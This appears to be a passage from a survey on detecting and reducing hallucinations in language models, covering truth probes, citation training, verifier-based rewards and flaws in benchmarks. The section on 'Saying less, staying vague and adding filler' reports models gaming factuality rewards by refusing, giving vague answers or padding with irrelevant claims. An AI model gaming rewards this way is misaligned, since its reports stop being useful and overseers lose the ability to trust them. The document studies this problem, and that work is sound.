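If the raters also label the training examples, a probe for expected approval looks perfectly accurate. For most facts about cities and chemical elements, the truth, the majority of documents and the raters' opinions agree, so a test on such facts can't distinguish between the first three rows. Distinguishing between them requires examples where the truth, the documents and the raters don't all agree, such as popular misconceptions.

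In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where a probe's information comes from. They trained probes to detect factually wrong answers from 12 models on four sets of questions. Then they blocked attention to the key words of each question and sorted the answers by whether the probe's verdict changed. Any set of verdicts can be divided this way, so the sorting alone doesn't prove that there are two kinds of signal, but it also predicted the results of other experiments. When the researchers removed the whole question and kept only the answer, the probe's scores changed substantially for the answers whose verdicts had changed earlier and hardly moved for the rest.

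When the probe relied on the question, the model's answer was more often right and usually involved a well-known subject. For obscure subjects, the probe more often relied on the answer alone. For a little-known bridge, a probe may therefore be detecting whether the answer resembles the model's usual mistakes, not whether it matches anything the model learned about that bridge.

A probe can also work on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues found that probes with adapters usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they checked another model's answers, so the signal can't depend entirely on the writing model's uncertainty. It may come from the reading model's knowledge, its familiarity with the names, or the style of invented text.

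Some evidence suggests that probes detect resemblance to the training data. *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (2025) reports that the separation between true and false statements in a model's activations collapses as the statements' form becomes less like the pretraining text, for example through typos or rewording. Clues in the test texts can also inflate a probe's score. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) controlled for these clues in *PARALLAX*, most detection methods performed near chance.

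### Looking for truth through negation

All the probes above learned from labels, which record only what a person or program judged correct. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

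For each question, the method uses two texts, such as "Did the Arlen Bridge open in 1931? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". It first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect the final word. It then looks for a linear probe that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

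(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

| p_yes | p_no | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss is almost the same if the probe has true and false reversed, so someone has to work out which end of the scale means "true". Azaria and Mitchell say the method gains only about 4% over asking the model, and object that it needs training examples on the same topic as the test.

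Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more basic objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Truth belongs to exactly one of a statement and its negation, but so do some other properties. For the bridge question, a probe that detected agreement with most travel sites could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. Its loss would be zero, even though the bridge did not open in 1931. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe generalized poorly to negated statements, whereas a probe for truth should generalize well to them.

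In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues strengthened the first objection. They proved that probes for arbitrary properties can reach the lowest possible loss, so a low loss alone is no reason to think a probe tracks truth. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about film reviews, and the method often found a probe that detected which word was added. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to follow her opinion instead of the correct answer. A probe of this kind might also find what a user or a rater is expected to believe.

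*Truth Is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, partly solves the problem with negation. It identifies two directions in the activations, one for truth and another whose relation to truth reverses in negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separated them, and the resulting probe worked on both kinds of statement. Because this approach uses labels again, a property correlated with truth could still produce the same result.

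In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for deciding whether activations represent a model's beliefs. The representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. High accuracy on a test meets only the first standard. The experiments with familiar names address the last, because changing the features changed whether the model answered. However, those experiments concern familiarity, not belief in a particular claim.

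### What familiarity says about the corpus

A familiarity signal is reasonable evidence that a subject appeared in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by what a model could recall and did not search its training corpus. However, they also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The "unknown" features were active more often for these titles and the "known" features less often, as expected if the features depend on exposure. Some titles may still have matched text from before the cutoff.

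The signal doesn't show whether a claim agrees with the training documents. A "known" feature at the end of "The Arlen Bridge" activates before the model writes a year, so its activation is the same whether the next words are "opened in 1931" or "opened in 1932". Familiarity with the name may even contribute to an error, if it leads the model to give a date it hasn't learned. An active "unknown" feature doesn't prove that a name is absent from the corpus either. Edith Marlow may appear there once, which may be too little for the model to learn to recognize her name.

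A perfect probe for truth would not measure corpus consistency either, since it would classify 1931 as false even though three documents support it. A probe for support would need labels from a search of the model's own corpus, which is possible for open models such as Olmo 3. None of the probes above was trained on such labels. The training examples would also have to include claims like 1932, where the subject is familiar and only the detail lacks support. Otherwise, the probe could score well by detecting familiarity alone.

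## Training a model to cite its sources and satisfy a checker

Most of the checks so far examine a model's outputs without changing the model. A developer can also change the model so that its answers are easier to trace to the training data or more likely to pass a verifier. Researchers have trained models to repeat trusted documents word for word and to name the document behind an answer, and have rewarded models when a verifier finds no errors.

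### Quoting the training data

The simplest approach is prompting, which needs no training. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tested in *According to* whether a model quotes more of its training data if the prompt asks it to. They added various instructions to questions, and the most effective was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." The model couldn't look anything up, so any quotations had to come from its weights.

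To measure quotation, they introduced the QUIP-Score:

QUIP = (25-character stretches of the answer that occur in the corpus) / (all 25-character stretches of the answer)

Twenty-five characters is about five words. "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1932." has 32 characters, counting spaces and the period, so it contains eight 25-character stretches. Six of them end before the last digit of the year, so they also occur in "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931." The sentence scores 6/8 = 0.75, although no document gives 1932 as the year. The true sentence "Edith Marlow designed the Arlen Bridge." scores 0.

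The instruction raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8% to 37.0% on questions that people had typed into Google. An instruction to use information from Reddit lowered it to 26.5%. For comparison, Wikipedia articles score 99.9% and a random sample of documents from a large training collection scores 17%. The share of right answers hardly changed, rising from 32.9% to 33.9% on the Google questions and falling from 77.8% to 76.6% on trivia questions. Small models did not quote more when asked.

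Answers that quote more also tend to be more accurate. Weller and colleagues checked 50 answers in each of four ranges of quoting score and found hallucinations in 20% of those scoring below 0.25 but only 6% of those above 0.75. This doesn't prove that quoting prevents errors, because models also quoted more about subjects that appear often in the training data, and they answer questions about those subjects more accurately anyway.

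Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used the same score to train models, in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program picks two answers of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more of Wikipedia.
3. Preference training makes the answer with more quotation more likely and the other one less likely.

The table gives the QUIP-Score for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained it only on the Google questions, so the last column shows whether the effect of the training carried over to a different kind of question.

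| Method | Google questions | Requests for simple explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| "According to" instruction | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Choosing the best of 32 answers | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Preference training | 54.5% | 41.4% |

The training lowered scores on four general tests slightly, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. But the share that were informative fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, apparently because the model declined to answer more often.

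When a model quotes more, the reader has less text to verify, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish one long quotation from many fragments. A model can join genuine fragments into a false sentence. The trained model also quotes articles without citing them, so the reader still needs a search tool to find the source.

### Citing a document from memory

Ordinary training does little to teach a model which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach this by putting an identifier in every document. They wrote 100,000 artificial documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and formed the identifiers from the people's last names, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on these documents, then on sample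 questions whose answers ended with the right identifier. The sample questions covered half of the documents, and they tested the model on the other half.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model seldom cited the right source in the test. The researchers think it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document but not with individual facts. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. The repetition made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A method with less overhead also worked reasonably well. It put the identifier only at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

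*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved to real documents from Wikipedia, the web crawl Common Crawl and the research archive arXiv, along with newly written fictional ones, totalling about 390 million tokens. Each document was identified by its title. As before, adding the title to the end of each document did little, so the researchers had language models write two kinds of question and answer as extra training text. In the first kind, the question named a document and asked about its contents, which trained the model to go from source to fact. In the second, the question drew on several related documents and the answer cited each one, which trained the model to go from fact to source. This extra text came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as much as the original documents.

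The table shows how often the citations were right. For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as right if another model judged that the document supported the claim. For the others, the citation had to match the one document the question was based on, which may reject some good citations.

| Source of the documents | Qwen 2.5 7B, titles only | Qwen 2.5 7B, with extra text | Qwen 2.5 3B, with extra text | GPT-4.1, no special training |
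|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.9% | 23.0% |
| Common Crawl | 8.9% | 29.3% | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| arXiv | 2.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| New fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | 10.5% | not tested |

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1. A program restricted the Qwen models to citing titles in the corpus, but Huang and colleagues couldn't apply this restriction to GPT-4.1. They also used a language model to write titles for web pages that lacked a good one, and GPT-4.1 had no access to those titles.

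Simply repeating the documents didn't help the model name the source of its own answers. In a separate test on the fictional documents, more repetition raised the model's success rate at naming a document from 27.0% to 74.6% when it had the full text, but the rate fell from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had only a question and its own answer. With the extra text, the rates were 95.2% and 54.2%. The model was still right about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct one did, so it wasn't only guessing plausible titles.

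Even in the best of the main results, about two thirds of the citations are wrong. Letting the model choose only real titles prevents it from inventing sources, but a wrong citation can be harder to recognize when the title is real. The method is also far from the scale of a full training corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 14,000 times larger than the corpus used here, and extra text seven times the size of Olmo 3's would be about 39 trillion tokens. Huang and colleagues found that citing from memory worked better than searching when the search engine was poor and worse when it was good, and that combining the two generally worked best.

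Even a correct citation doesn't show where the model learned the fact. The model may cite document 2 for the year 1931 even though documents 1 and 3 contributed just as much.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

A verifier can also grade the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this with two Qwen3 models, using prompts from real conversations. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a search program finds the most relevant passages in web pages that the researchers collected beforehand. A larger model then compares each whole answer with the passages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

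Because "I don't know" contradicts nothing, it always earns the full reward. A model could therefore maximize its reward by declining every question. To prevent this, training maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how much the probabilities of answers have changed, and β sets how heavily such changes count against the model.

The researchers compared this binary reward with preference training and with a graded reward based on VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks how many the evidence supports. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of answers. All results are for Qwen3 8B.

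| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On short questions about less popular subjects, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When prompted to guess, it was as accurate as before, so the training had not erased the other facts.

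Like RARR, the reward is lenient about claims that the documents don't address. The tests on long answers counted such claims as errors, which makes the improvement more convincing. But both the reward and the tests used outside documents, not Qwen's training data.

### Saying less, staying vague and adding filler

A model can also earn a higher reward without becoming more accurate. The table compares three rewards for answers about the Arlen Bridge, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes. S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The formula S/(1 + T) is the main part of the reward in the FactGRPO method.

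| Answer | S | T | S/T | S/(1 + T) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specific facts | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Five specific facts and a wrong year | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0 |
| The same six claims and five true but irrelevant ones | 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0 |
| "It opened in the twentieth century" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

Adding irrelevant facts raises both graded rewards even though the answer still contains the wrong year. The binary reward does not increase when filler is added, but it favors short and vague answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time.

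Several of these shortcuts have appeared in training. When Chen and colleagues reduced β to a third of its value, the binary reward led to very short, uninformative answers. The graded reward led to trivially true generalities and to accurate but irrelevant statements. The verifier could not detect these changes, but the score on the separate quality test fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* by counting claims and refusals as well as accuracy. They retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, which did not include the binary reward. FAITH, which trains on short trivia answers, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its biographies were about one word long and averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with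 12.0 for the untrained model. Another method, FLAME, raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining to answer more often, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

The evidence that training adds filler is weaker. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of its biographies contained some. But training doesn't seem to have produced more of them in this experiment. Removing them lowered the average number of supported claims from 10.1 to 9.0 for the trained model and from 12.0 to 10.6 for the untrained one.

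A better verifier doesn't fix a reward that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a strong verifier and a checklist of desired features. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

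The verifier's mistakes also cause trouble, because training rewards a wrong answer that passes as much as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives when this makes the reward rise while correctness falls. It proposes auditing some of the answers and using those labels to correct the training, so labeled errors help in practice much as they do in the theorem on detection. Filtering matters even when a model is its own verifier. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) found that training on unfiltered answers made a model worse at coding.

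### Testing the methods again

None of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained matched its published results in full. On their common tests, only two methods improved significantly on the untrained model. FactGRPO showed a small improvement after they discounted irrelevant claims, and FAITH showed a misleading one with its very short answers. They trained each method only once and often for less time than its inventors had (FactGRPO got a tenth of the original training), so longer runs might do better. Their measurements also depended heavily on the evidence they used. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, more than the difference between any two methods that gave full-length answers.

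The binary reward has had mixed results since 2025. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. In their method, VeriScore checked each step of a model's reasoning and labeled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. They trained the model on the results, which taught it to label its own reasoning and rely on the steps it labeled reliable. The scores below combine the share and number of supported claims, averaged over five tests.

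| Model | Untrained | Binary reward | Training with reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The binary reward clearly helped Llama but had almost no effect on Qwen3 8B, the model for which Chen and colleagues reported large gains. The different metric probably doesn't fully explain this, because a model that keeps its correct claims and drops most of the wrong ones, as theirs did in biographies, should also score higher here. Training with reliability labels did better on every model, but VeriScore both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned what VeriScore accepts.

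### Making "I don't know" worthwhile

Ordinary tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and scoring it as follows:

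- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p = t and positive when p is larger, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues list it as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

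| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold, and that the main benchmarks should adopt the rule, not only special tests for hallucination. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. Otherwise, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores better can depend on the penalty.

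Rewards used in training also imply a threshold for how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it earns more than declining. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns more on average only when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p is above two thirds. A model that is right less often than that can earn more by declining every question than by answering every question, and in some of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model trained with KnowRL did end up refusing. Chen and colleagues' binary reward is stricter still, since declining earns as much as a right answer and only the penalty for departing from the original model keeps the model answering.

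Any such rule depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The counting model gives 1931 a probability of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.75 it should not give a year for the Arlen Bridge's opening. If its corpus contained 300 copies of the mistake, it would give 1931 a probability of about 0.99, answer 1931 even at a threshold of 0.9, and lose 9 points.

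## Measuring whether a detector works

A rule that penalizes wrong answers helps only if something can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Papers on hallucination detectors often report an AUROC of 0.9 or more, but several audits since 2025 have traced high scores to the way researchers built the tests. Before relying on a published score, one should find out:

1. what the labels mean: false, unsupported by the input, or absent from the training corpus
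2. where the errors came from
3. whether an answer's length or wording is enough to give the errors away
4. how common errors will be in actual use
5. what each check costs.

### What the labels mean

RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers that models wrote from supplied passages, labels anything the passage doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. Tests that use TriviaQA usually apply the label to wrong answers. Other sets mix the two standards. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, which counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or if it conflicts with the user's request or the earlier conversation. In one example, a user asked how to make a drug and the model described the drug instead. AuthenHallu labels this answer a hallucination, although it contains no false statement for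 a detector to find.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several sources of labels with human judgments of truth. Labels based on support from a reference answer wrongly marked some correct answers as hallucinations. If the reference answer is "1913" and a model adds that Edith Marlow designed the bridge, a strict judge may reject the addition because the reference doesn't mention her. The paper recommends telling judges to distinguish claims that contradict the reference from claims that are absent from it, and checking automatic labels against a small human-labeled set.

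Many researchers get their labels from word overlap. ROUGE-L, a score first developed for summaries, looks for the longest series of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. If P is the share of the answer's words in that series and R is the share of the reference's words, the score is 2PR/(P + R). An answer that scores below 0.3 usually counts as a hallucination. For the Arlen Bridge, which opened in 1913, this can go wrong in both directions:

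| Reference | Answer | P | R | Score | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1913 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | correct | yes |
| 1913 | The Arlen Bridge opened in 1913 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.29 | hallucination | yes |
| in 1913 | in 1931 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | correct | no |

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared two automatic ways of labelling answers with human judgment. Three people judged 200 answers from a Mistral model to questions that users had typed into Google. They agreed that an answer was wrong in 40% of the cases where word overlap marked it as wrong, and in 74% of the cases where GPT-4o mini did. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both methods are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

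Changing the labels changed the detectors' scores. On the same questions, the AUROC of perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model finds its own answer, fell from 0.852 with word-overlap labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divided by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, fell from 0.836 to 0.729. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, both methods' average scores over three datasets rose by about 0.01, so using word-overlap labels doesn't always inflate a detector's score.

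Labels from a language model have a different weakness, because the detector may be a language model too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers based on supplied documents, which were labeled by people and also by a model. A detector that used nearly the same prompt as the labeling model, plus three examples, had an F1 score of 0.93 against the model's labels but only 0.69 against the human ones. (F1 is given by the formula above, with precision as P and recall as R.) The 0.93 mostly shows that the detector and the labeling model make the same mistakes.

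Human annotators also make mistakes. The TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed, so each sentence received up to six votes.

A detector's score also depends on the unit being scored. Suppose a model writes "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1932." The detector marks "1932" as the error, while an annotator has marked "opened in 1932". The prediction scores 0 if the two marks must be identical, 0.44 by the F1 of the marked characters, and 1 if the test is only whether the sentence contains an error. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of benchmarks and detectors, gives a similar example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

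They also treated human annotators as detectors, scoring each one against the majority of the others. The annotators averaged 0.29 when marks had to match exactly and 0.65 when scored character by character, so a detector's low score may only reflect disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Their metric gives full credit to any mark inside the annotated passage. Because marking a single character of each passage earns a perfect score while covering 3% of the text, they advise also reporting a measure of overlap.

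### Where the errors came from

The quickest way to get hallucinations is to tell a model to write them. For *HaluEval* (2023), researchers told a model to act as a generator of hallucinated answers, then filtered the results for plausibility. Belikova and Rykov call such errors synthetic. Natural errors are those a model makes while trying to do its task. Researchers can also provoke errors, for example by withholding the document needed to answer a question, and these fall between synthetic and natural.

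Errors that a model was asked to produce are much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained the same classifier, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, separately on three datasets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, which contains requested errors, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, whose errors are natural. On HaluEval, the classifier had probably learned to recognize the style of answers invented on request.

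Errors that a model makes naturally may still be answers to questions that real users wouldn't ask. AuthenHallu avoids this by using 400 English conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%), and the rate was 60% for mathematics and for dates and times. These results cover only models from 2023 and exclude requests for stories and code.

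Ren and colleagues then asked six newer models whether each answer contained a hallucination. The results are in percent. The first row, which is not from the paper, shows what a program would score by flagging every answer.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 31.4 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
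| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 |

Mistral scored below the program that flags everything, and Llama barely beat it. A majority vote of three models reached 62.7, no better than Qwen alone, probably because the models tend to miss the same errors. The F1 between pairs of annotators averaged only 73.8, so the best result is closer to human performance than it looks. None of the models could search for evidence, so these results may not apply to verifiers with access to documents.

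### When length or wording gives the errors away

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, perhaps because a model that has made a mistake then elaborates on it. Janiak and colleagues therefore tested length alone as a detector. The table shows the average AUROC over three sets of questions, with labels from GPT-4o mini. EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary between several answers to the same question.

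| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average answer length did better than EigenScore on Mistral and nearly as well on Llama. Semantic entropy did slightly better than every measure of length on both models. EigenScore had a correlation of more than 0.8 with length on both models, so it may largely be a computationally heavy way to measure answer length.

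Word-overlap labels make this worse because a long answer gets a low score even when it is right. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, the AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's audit, PARALLAX, looked for clues in the wording that a detector could use. It covered 22 detection methods, six collections of text and 12 open models, but it ran the full set of methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the collections put both the right answer and the hallucinated one in the prompt, so a detector that reads the model's activations can pick up differences between the two texts without detecting anything about the model's uncertainty.

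To measure this problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a control called TxtEmb, which uses only the text of the answers. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words (TF-IDF), and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. "It opened in 1913" and "It opened in 1931" share three of their four words, so with equal weights the similarity is 3/4. If the years have three times the weight of the other words, it is 3/(1 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.25.

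The control uses no information about the model, so if it separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a detector does, the detector's score is no evidence that activations reveal errors. The researchers flagged any result within 0.05 of the control's. The formula gives one number for a pair of answers, and the paper doesn't explain the further step needed to score each answer separately.

The control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Two activation methods scored 1.00 on HaluEval, but the difference from the control's 0.98 is too small to be meaningful. The most direct test used DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, which measures how activations change between a model's upper layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on the original HaluEval and 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

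Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that methods scoring 0.85 to 1.00 fall to near chance without such clues. Several methods do, but the paper reports scores before and after removing the clues only for DRIFT. For the others, it compares scores across collections that also differ in subject and labels. Many methods were near chance even on the original HaluEval, so the clues had not helped them.

A detector can also respond to faults other than false statements. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that scores based on the geometry of activations also responded to irrelevant, incoherent and incomplete answers. On the most severe factual errors, the best of these scores reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics but only 0.65 on counting problems.

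### Which results survive

Two collections in PARALLAX, HaluBench and RAGTruth, have no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, DRIFT and a simple probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, averaged 0.56. This is the strongest positive result in the audit, though wording may explain part of it. The text-only control's HaluBench score is 0.77 in one table and about 0.50 in a figure, but the probes scored well above even the higher value.

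The probes did not carry over to other material. DRIFT scored 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench, and 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth. A developer would have to train such a probe on labeled examples from the intended use, though about 250 examples were nearly enough on TruthfulQA.

Most methods failed on RAGTruth. The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance, but its table has two scores outside that range, 0.78 for a method based on how activations vary between samples and 0.39 for another probe.

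A second large comparison disagrees. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with four models in full. Each model wrote its own answers and GPT-4o mini labeled them. Here are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | General questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
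| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| MIND, a probe that needs no human labels | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

Across the four models, Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth, where PARALLAX had found 0.46. One likely reason for the gap is that PARALLAX used RAGTruth's human labels, which belong to answers that six older models wrote. Chen and colleagues list those models, and none is among PARALLAX's 12. The activations therefore came from a model reading another model's text, and could not show how uncertain the model that wrote it had been. This may not be the whole explanation, since Obeso and colleagues found that their probes performed almost as well when they checked another model's answers.

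The labels also differ. GPT-4o mini may make labeling mistakes that a probe can learn to predict, whereas PARALLAX's human labels are harder to imitate. RAGTruth also tests whether a passage supports a statement, and there is no particular reason to expect a detector of the model's uncertainty to flag a true statement that the model makes confidently but the passage doesn't contain. Nobody appears to have varied these conditions one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

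OpenHalDet also has weaknesses. It doesn't include length or a text-only control among its 16 methods. None of the more than 500 scores in its main table is below 0.5, although many are within a few points of it and chance alone should push some below. The researchers may have reversed detectors that did worse than guessing, which would make weak methods look slightly useful but would not explain a score of 0.78.

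Access to the model's internals did not guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use only text averaged 0.661, those that use probabilities 0.665 and those that use activations 0.659. The best individual probes scored above these averages, but so did some simple methods, such as perplexity, which reached 0.83 on tool calls without any training.

Researchers who build detectors respond to the criticism about length by pointing out that if wrong answers are longer, any good detector's scores will correlate with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests this for a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On one set of questions, the detector's correlation with length was −0.13 to −0.16 for three models. Controlling for whether the answers were correct brought it to −0.02 to −0.04. On TriviaQA, though, the correlation stayed at about −0.17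 for two of the models after the same control, so the detector responds somewhat to length itself.

For one model, Agnimo and colleagues found that the share of RAGTruth answers with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. But they found no consistent link between length and the uncertainty measures they studied, and conclude that length alone doesn't explain how well all of them work. Comparing answers of similar length is a more convincing test. The Latent Critic held up well in such a comparison, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also report that its mistakes barely correlated with any output feature they examined (0.09 at most).

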